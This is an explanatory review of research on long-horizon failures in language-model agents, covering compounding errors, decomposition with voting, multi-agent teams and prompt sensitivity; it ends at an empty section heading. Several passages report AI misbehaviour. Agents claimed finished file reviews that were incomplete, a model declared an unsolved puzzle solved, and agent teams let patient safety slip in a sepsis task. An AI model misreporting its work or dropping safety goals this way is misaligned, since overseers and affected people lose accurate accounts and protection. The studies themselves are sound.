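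### A task with nothing to plan

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model both the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The model has nothing to plan because it is given each word to look up.

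The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete 69 turns without a mistake in about half its runs.

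Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was keeping track of a changing total while doing something else. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number.

Formatting mistakes explain only a small part of the failures, and setting the temperature to zero left the pattern unchanged. Larger models lasted many more turns before failing, although nearly all the models could do a single step. Their advantage can't come from knowing more, because the prompt supplied all the knowledge they needed.

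### Errors that lead to more errors

In the simple model, step accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. The decline therefore reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. If a model's total is $60 too high after letter 12 and it handles every later letter correctly, the total stays $60 too high but all the later turns count as correct.

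A model might become less accurate because the context gets longer, whatever it contains, or because the model can see its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones. They varied the share of wrong answers, kept the context length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes lowered accuracy. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

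Making models bigger helped with long histories but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors rose. This is possibly because the first stage of training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total. The same tendency lets a model learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, so it isn't simply a defect.

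Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs of more realistic tasks, which other researchers had already annotated. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text-based world. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the results from altered histories, because a repeated mistake may not be caused by the first. A model that misunderstands the 30-day limit will misapply it at letter 5 and again at letter 25, even if it can't see its earlier work.

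In the dictionary task, removing older turns from the context reduced the problem, since the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to check themselves worked less well. When Gemma3 models rechecked their whole history at every turn, accuracy rose at first, but the checking used up the context window, so they failed sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

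### What reasoning tokens changed

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they could reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their old answers, so each turn was close to a fresh start.

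Just asking models to work step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma3 models, which hadn't had this kind of training, still got worse as the errors in their history increased, even when they wrote out their working.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers gave a model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed with more than six words. With it, the leading models of 2025 differed enormously:

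| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Under the simple model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.81% and GPT-5's to about 99.99%. This difference of less than 0.2 percentage points makes GPT-5's horizon 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These counts come from 20 to 50 runs per model on an unusually simple task. A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so a future model might learn to do it without working through the steps. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of small matrices to multiply, where the steps are harder to skip. Without reasoning, models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and with reasoning they managed considerably more. Models need to perform well on such tasks to do long real work, but that doesn't guarantee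 they can do it, because real work usually offers many possible actions at each step.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

An argument about a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, partly motivated these experiments. In it, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 8 need 255 and 15 need 32,767.

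The other puzzles involved swapping two sets of checkers along a line, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river under rules about who could be left with whom. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. Simulators checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat those with it and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models began to reason less as the puzzles grew, although most were well within their token limits. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They took these results as evidence of a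 basic limit on how these models reason.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had failed to separate reasoning from the ability to write out long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks, so larger puzzles were impossible to answer in full. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer short. Some of the river puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, had no solution, but the test still scored models as failing them.

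Lawsen then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. The models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The reply shows that some of the recorded failures were faults in the test, and that a model unable to list thousands of moves may still be able to give the method that generates them. But it doesn't explain why most models collapsed before nine disks, since a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Lawsen acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write. That may explain some failures, but others are plainly wrong moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen3-4B, without reasoning, solved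 the seven-disk puzzle correctly up to move 22 and then put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued with invalid moves and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest possible solution has 127 moves.

Writing the program is also a different task from carrying it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with a solution only a few lines long. A model that writes those lines shows that it knows the plan, but Shojaee and colleagues had already supplied the plan in one of their experiments, and the results didn't improve. Their experiment shows that leading models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred simple moves, not that they failed to understand the puzzle. Sinha and colleagues make the same point, because the models followed the plan correctly for many moves before making a mistake.

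A user who only wants the result should therefore ask for a program wherever a program can do the work. In the company's task, a program can add the refunds, but the model still has to read the letters and apply the policy. If the model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, having a program do the 40 additions raises the chance of a correct batch from 55% to 67%.

Execution errors alone don't explain some of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, typically going wrong by about the fourth move. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows mechanically from a known method, whereas the river puzzle requires searching for moves that won't cause trouble later. Shojaee and colleagues also suspect that models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

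### When an early choice ruins the rest

A model can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it started down the wrong path. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that an agent answers by moving from fact to fact through a network. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, the agent would go from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The researchers made sure that the network contained a path to the answer for every question.

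They compared three ways of choosing moves, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. The first took whichever next move scored best. The second kept several promising paths open but ranked them by the same kind of score. The third looked ahead, simulating what would follow each move before choosing one. As questions required longer paths, accuracy fell quickly with the first method. Keeping several paths open helped only a little, while looking ahead slowed the decline.

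Most of the damage came from the first move. Both methods that relied on immediate scores often picked a first move that looked good but didn't lead to a useful result, and they rarely recovered from an early error. When Wang and colleagues forced a correct first move, the three methods did equally well, and when they forced a bad one, all three failed. This is strong evidence that the first move caused the difference, at least in this setting.

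They also proved that an agent choosing moves by their immediate scores can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible plan, however many paths it keeps open. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this. It also assumes that the scores ignore what happens later. The measured failure rates probably don't carry over to the best models of late 2026, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and current reasoning models can consider several plans in their reasoning tokens before they act.

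The same thing can happen with the complaints. Suppose a model first splits the letters into emails and web forms and works through one group at a time. It handles each letter correctly, but it never sees the two letters about the kettle together, so it pays $60 twice. Improving its accuracy on each step wouldn't help, because none of the steps went wrong.

### Steps that don't follow reading order

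The simple model also assumes that only the number of steps and their difficulty matter. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) kept both the same and changed only the order. Its prompts contained between 10 and 300 questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and each question ended with an instruction about which one to answer next. In the linear version, that was always the next question on the page. In the jumping version, the model had to skip ahead by a fixed number and continue counting from the top when it passed the end. With five questions and a jump of two, for instance, the order would be 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

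The table gives average accuracy in percent for six open models. The first column of results comes from asking each question separately.

| Model | Separate questions | Reading order | Jumping order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8 | 55.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 80.5 | 51.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 75.3 | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 67.1 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
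| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 55.7 | 27.2 | 1.8 |

Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, were correct answers to some other question in the prompt, so the models could produce many answers that they failed to put in the right place. In the jumping version, nearly all correct answers came within the first 20 or so questions. After that, models tended to lose their place, return to questions they had already answered or stop before they had finished. Accuracy also fell as prompts grew longer, even in reading order. It fell substantially between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, although these models can accept 131,000 or more.

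The scoring makes the collapse look more gradual in some places and more severe in others than it was. The model had to return a list of answers without question numbers, so skipping one question could shift every later answer into the wrong position. In reading order, gpt-oss-120b averaged 55% but had a median of 76%, which suggests it did well on many prompts and lost nearly everything on others. Letting it label each answer with its question number might have prevented some of this, but Jaffe and colleagues didn't test that.

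RIFT supplies the order of the steps, so its failures don't come from poor planning. The same questions became far harder when the next one was elsewhere on the page, which shows that a model's accuracy on each step depends partly on how the steps are laid out. Written policies often have this structure. If the company's rule 2 refers to rule 7 for damaged goods, and rule 7 refers back to rule 4 for claims over $50, the model has to jump around the prompt for every such letter. Putting the rules in the order the model needs them removes that difficulty without changing the policy.

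### Mistakes that the model corrects

The formula p^t leaves out error correction, so it underestimates the chance of success on long tasks when a model can notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error in 0.5% of steps but finds and fixes 80% of those errors before they affect the result. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, which is equivalent to a step accuracy of 99.9%. If the model never spoils a correct step while checking, its chance of getting 120 steps right rises from 55% to 89%.

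Whether a model can do this depends mainly on whether something reveals the mistake. A faulty program may crash or fail a test, and the model can then look for the cause. Rechecking its work without new information may help the model little, as the failed self-checks in the dictionary task show. In the complaints task, a few errors leave signs that the model can detect, such as a report that covers 39 letters instead of 40, or refunds by category that don't add up to the total. A refund approved under the wrong rule leaves no such sign, so p^t is a better guide for those decisions than for programming.

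A model also has to correct its mistakes in time. It can fix a mistake in its table, but it can't easily take back money it has already paid out. Sinha and colleagues left self-correction out of their measure of task accuracy, so their horizons describe how far a model gets before its first mistake and don't account for recovery.

### How long a task models can complete now

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to one half.

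In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' AI research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The 2025 step counts therefore describe models that are probably several doublings behind.

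A time horizon is not the time a model spends working, and it can't be converted into a number of steps. Models usually finish faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, a model may write a program in one go where a person would build it up gradually. METR also excludes length that comes only from repetition. It would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the work. If a clerk needs six minutes per complaint, 40 complaints take four hours, but by METR's reasoning most of that work is a six-minute task done 40 times. A model with a horizon much longer than four hours could therefore still get the batch wrong.

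The two measures give very different results for GPT-5. METR put its time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In the dictionary task, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, which would take a person about six hours at ten seconds each.

Results on METR's tasks don't fit a series of independent steps either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come only from random errors building up, most tasks of that length would have had mixed results. Instead, some tasks contained an obstacle that it couldn't get past.

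The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

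The exact number of hours is also uncertain, because it depends on timings from a limited number of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence that models are becoming able to do longer tasks is firmer than any particular figure for how long those tasks are.

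Models have also progressed less on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of the complaints task is closer to checkable work, since each refund follows from a written rule. But deciding whether to believe a customer who says the kettle arrived broken requires judgement, and a longer time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model will decide well.

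## Splitting a task into separate calls

Errors build up over a long task, but the company can divide the work instead of waiting for a more accurate model. Decomposition means splitting a task into parts and giving each part to the model in a separate call, which is one request with its own prompt and answer.

### Dividing up the complaints

Someone first has to decide how to divide the task. For the complaints, an obvious choice is one call for each letter and a final call for the report. They then have to decide what information, or state, to pass between calls. Each letter's call needs that letter and the eight refund rules, but not the other 39 letters or the twelve rules of form. It returns a short record with the complaint's number, its category, the refund and the rule that determined the refund.

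The software runs each call in a fresh context and checks the record, for example by confirming that the refund isn't larger than the price. A program then adds up the 40 refunds. The last call receives the records and the total and writes the report, following the twelve rules of form.

Each call now has a short context and at most twelve rules instead of twenty. The model can't see its earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning can't occur, and the company can rerun one bad call without repeating the rest. But the number of decisions stays the same, so under the p^t model, the batch improves only if each decision becomes more accurate or something catches the errors.

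Splitting also prevents any one call from comparing letters. The two letters about the kettle go to different calls, so improving the single-letter prompt can't reveal the duplicate. Each record also has to include the customer, product and order date, and a further step has to compare the records. Forty records form 780 pairs, which a program can compare instantly if the letters give order numbers. If they don't, a model may have to judge the likely matches.

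*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested a task that depends on comparing pairs. In its system, the input stays outside the model's context, and the model writes code that cuts it into pieces, calls a model on the pieces and stores the results. The input was about 32,000 tokens, well within what GPT-5 can accept. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 43.9 when it handled the text through code alone, and 58.0 when its code could also call the smaller GPT-5 mini. A task can therefore be split even if its parts must be compared, as long as the split includes a step for comparing them.

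### One step per call, with a vote

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, and solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For most of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, accuracy had collapsed before the puzzle reached nine disks.

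Each call makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt. MAKER requests the same step several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs of confused reasoning. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 1 in 10 for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

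Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that there is only one wrong alternative. The vote picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If each step is 99.5% accurate and an answer must lead by two votes to win (k = 2), the wrong answer wins at about 1 step in 40,000. This raises the chance of getting all 120 steps of the complaints task right from 55% to 99.7%, and takes about two calls per step.

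Voting helps only when the right answer is the more likely one. The table shows how often the vote picks it.

| Chance that a single answer is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 12% |

For the million-step puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. But it grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call. At 99% accuracy per step, only 37% of answers containing 100 steps would be entirely correct, and it would take many attempts for one answer to build up a lead.

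The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, though, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, so a few steps were much harder than the rest.

MAKER shows that a small model can carry out a very long plan, but not that it can make one, since the prompt supplied the strategy and the researchers decided what counted as a step. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as a refund of $45. Two calls will almost never write the same one-page report.

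### Steps on which the model is consistently wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a much shorter puzzle on which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping them. With 13 checkers of each colour, this takes 195 moves. The prompt again contained the best strategy and each step had its own call, but OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the puzzle at that size, with or without voting.

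The two puzzles differ in where the errors fall. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen a correct move but written down the new board incorrectly, for example by leaving one red checker out of a long row. Because it repeats the same mistake, the wrong board gets the most votes. The next call starts from that board and has no history that could reveal the error.

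The researchers' alternative, which they also call LEAD, makes the model look ahead when its answers conflict:

1. The model predicts the next step several times from the current board. If all the answers agree, the system accepts them and moves on.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps in a row, starting once from the current board and once from the board before it.
3. The system throws away any prediction that contradicts the step already taken, and the model tries again.
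4. Each remaining prediction gives one vote on the current step, and the process repeats until one answer leads by three.

Having a call predict further ahead can expose a mistake that leads to a contradiction later. Starting the call earlier helps because the model may handle a hard step well after an easier one. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when the call began at that step, 74% of the time when it began one step earlier, and every time when it began two steps earlier.

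The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One step per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
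| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers of each colour but mostly failed with 13, 15 or 17. One or two hard steps that appear only at some sizes could explain this pattern, but the length of the task can't.

LEAD looks ahead only if the first answers disagree, so it misses errors they all share. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, each model's first answers were often unanimous but wrong, and the researchers had to raise the number of first answers to 70 to get the results in the table. LEAD also uses more tokens than voting. To solve a puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens with LEAD and 1.5 million with voting.

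Letting each call cover several steps can work better than giving every step its own call. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when each call took as many steps as the model chose and a fresh call then continued from the resulting board. Pushkin and Abbé think this worked because a call could start with easy steps and continue correctly through a hard one.

Handling the complaints may involve hard steps too. If a model misreads the 30-day rule whenever a letter mentions two dates, all ten votes on such a letter will give the same wrong refund. Different models had trouble with largely different steps in Checkers Jumping, so adding a vote from a second model probably helps more than adding another from the first. Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models but didn't test it.

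### Problems that no agent is responsible for

Many harnesses now split work among agents. Each agent is a model with its own context and tools, and can take many turns before it reports back. Usually a main agent divides the task and writes instructions for several subagents.

A subagent knows only what its instructions contain. *SearchSwarm* (2026) reports that when these are too brief, subagents search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent has already confirmed. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving models a task already divided into parts, so that they only had to assign the parts to agents and specify which results each agent should receive. In simulated runs, preserving important information mattered more than adding agents, and failing to pass on needed results reduced the benefit of working in parallel. The simulator's scores correlated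 at 0.82 with the quality of real runs, though that figure comes from only six models.

Agents can also leave a problem to someone else even when they have the information they need. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

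The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of cases the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well a team will do on the next, even with the same model.

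Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group is less likely to act on a problem than someone working alone. A model judge checked the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did all three less often. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

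Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and it seems to have worked by making them more cautious. All the results come from Claude models, so teams of other models may behave differently.

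If eight agents each handled five complaints, a reviewer who checked each group separately would still miss that two letters were about the same kettle when those letters were in different groups. One agent should be responsible for the refund total, with access to every record and permission to change any refund.

### Whether the split supplies part of the ability

The objection that help can supply an ability the model lacks also applies to splitting, because whoever designs the split does part of the task. When the company adds a step that compares every pair of records, it has worked out how to find duplicates, and the model only has to make the comparisons.

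Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of connected parts. It solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% when it used their system and chose its own split, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained a person's hints about how to divide the problems. More than half the improvement came with the hints. The rest can't all be due to good splitting, because the system also let the model run code.

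The results varied widely by subject. When GPT-5.2 split the problems itself, its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. With the hints, it reached 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science. Within this system, then, the model could solve many of the parts but often divided the problems badly.

The objection is right about planning, because a model's success with a split it was given is no evidence that it could have found that split itself. The objection matters less to the company, which can design a split once and reuse it every month. But the company shouldn't conclude that the model could handle a new kind of task without that help.

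### How well models divide work themselves

A suitable split always exists in principle. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that calls itself on smaller parts of a problem can solve any computable problem, and that it can need exponentially less context than a model working in a single context. The proof doesn't show that a real model will find the split or get each part right.

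*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge when to delegate. It marked 89 of its 166 office tasks as needing subagents and the other 77 as suitable for one agent. The table shows how often some of the models delegated in each group.

| Model | Delegated when needed | Delegated when not needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% |
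| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated about equally often in both groups, so it hardly distinguished between them. With access to subagents, it cost $4.20 more per task than when it worked alone, and its success rate was lower. Kimi K3 delegated less. Its success rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with subagents than alone, and it cost $0.40 less per task. The harness was based on a coding product from Kimi's developer, which may have given Kimi an advantage.

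A good split doesn't always raise the success rate. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the split they considered ideal for each task. The model followed these plans closely and finished in fewer steps, but it succeeded about as often as it did alone and cost roughly three times as much. The plans were designed to save time and keep contexts short, and the model could apparently already do most of the tasks within its ability without them.

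Combining results seems to be harder for models than dividing the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin et al., 2026) tested ten models as coordinators that could assign work but not do it. Across the models, a model judge gave lower scores for combining results than for splitting tasks or delegating them. A duplicate complaint can be seen only when the results are combined, so the company has good reason to use a program for that step where it can.

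The final report may also fail to show that some of the work wasn't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, and the models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Six of the models covered more files when they were required to use subagents. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they usually either claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap. The company should therefore count the 40 records itself.

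Whether splitting is worth the extra calls depends on what the model would do alone. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a large gain for GPT-5.5 on data analysis when a planner asked for specific evidence and specialist agents had to return it. This took 4 to 16 times as many model calls, so the researchers also gave a single agent a larger budget. It usually took one action and then repeated its answer until the budget ran out. In 50–86% of runs, that was the answer it had given before looking at any data. Splitting the task got GPT-5.5 to do an investigation that it didn't start by itself.

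Splitting a task helps less when one agent already does the necessary work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require several linked facts when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that separating planning from execution helped weaker models a little, but a single agent remained competitive and cheaper.

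A prompt can also improve how a model divides its work. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model stayed in charge of each task and gave easy parts, such as running tests, to a small model on the user's own hardware. This cut the leading model's cost by 67% on long coding tasks without making the results worse. Most of the saving came from a short instruction that told the leading model to do the main coding work itself.

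## Finding a prompt that works

Users can't reliably predict which instruction will help, as the short one in *Delegent* did. Wording, order, solved examples and answer format can all change a model's results, and the company can learn the effect of a change only by running the new prompt. It can't try every prompt, because its eight refund rules alone can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

Early models already had this problem. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies, mostly from 2021 to 2023, in which predictions changed with the format of the prompt, the names of the possible answers, and the choice and order of solved examples.

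### Guidance that helps one model and harms another

Advice that works for one model can fail on its successor. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts for school maths problems. One contained only the problem, and another also asked the model to think step by step. The third added strict rules, including a ban on common sense and on any knowledge the problem didn't provide. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict rules and 93 with the plain step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 did better with the step-by-step prompt, scoring 96.4% on 1,317 problems, compared with 94.0% for both the strict rules and the problem alone.

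According to Khan, the rules stopped GPT-4o from making plausible but wrong assumptions, while GPT-5 took them too literally. In one problem, Sarah sells lemonade for $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the strict rules, GPT-5 answered that it couldn't determine her income, because the phrase might mean the same total.

There is stronger evidence that the strict rules hurt GPT-5 than that they helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 made 31 more mistakes with them, a difference that chance would rarely produce, while GPT-4o gained only four problems. One of Khan's examples of that gain is also wrong. The problem is to find the sixth term of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, which rises by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The answer should be 17, which GPT-4o gave with the plain prompt, but Khan counts 18 as correct.

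Advice about planning has mixed effects too. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 sliding puzzles, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles into order on a 3-by-3 grid. GPT-5 solved about 8% of them when the prompt contained only the rules. Adding three examples with step-by-step working raised this to 22%, and examples that followed a simple search method raised it to 30%. Both kinds of example lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5-mini had solved only about four puzzles without examples and Gemini only one, so they lost at most a few puzzles, which is much more likely to happen by luck than GPT-5's rise from about 4 puzzles to 15.

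Schepanowski and Ling also tried giving the models a list of legal moves and asking for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every run. Each call included only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model probably had to plan afresh every time. MAKER also asked for one move per call and succeeded, but its prompt contained the strategy.

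The best prompt also depends on the size of the model. For *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tried many prompt styles on five model families before testing models on picture tasks designed for children. Richer prompts that helped models with at least four billion weights often hurt smaller ones, and asking the smaller ones to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy substantially. They chose a minimal prompt for the main test because even its worst results held up well across models and tasks.

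### When asking for more changes the answer

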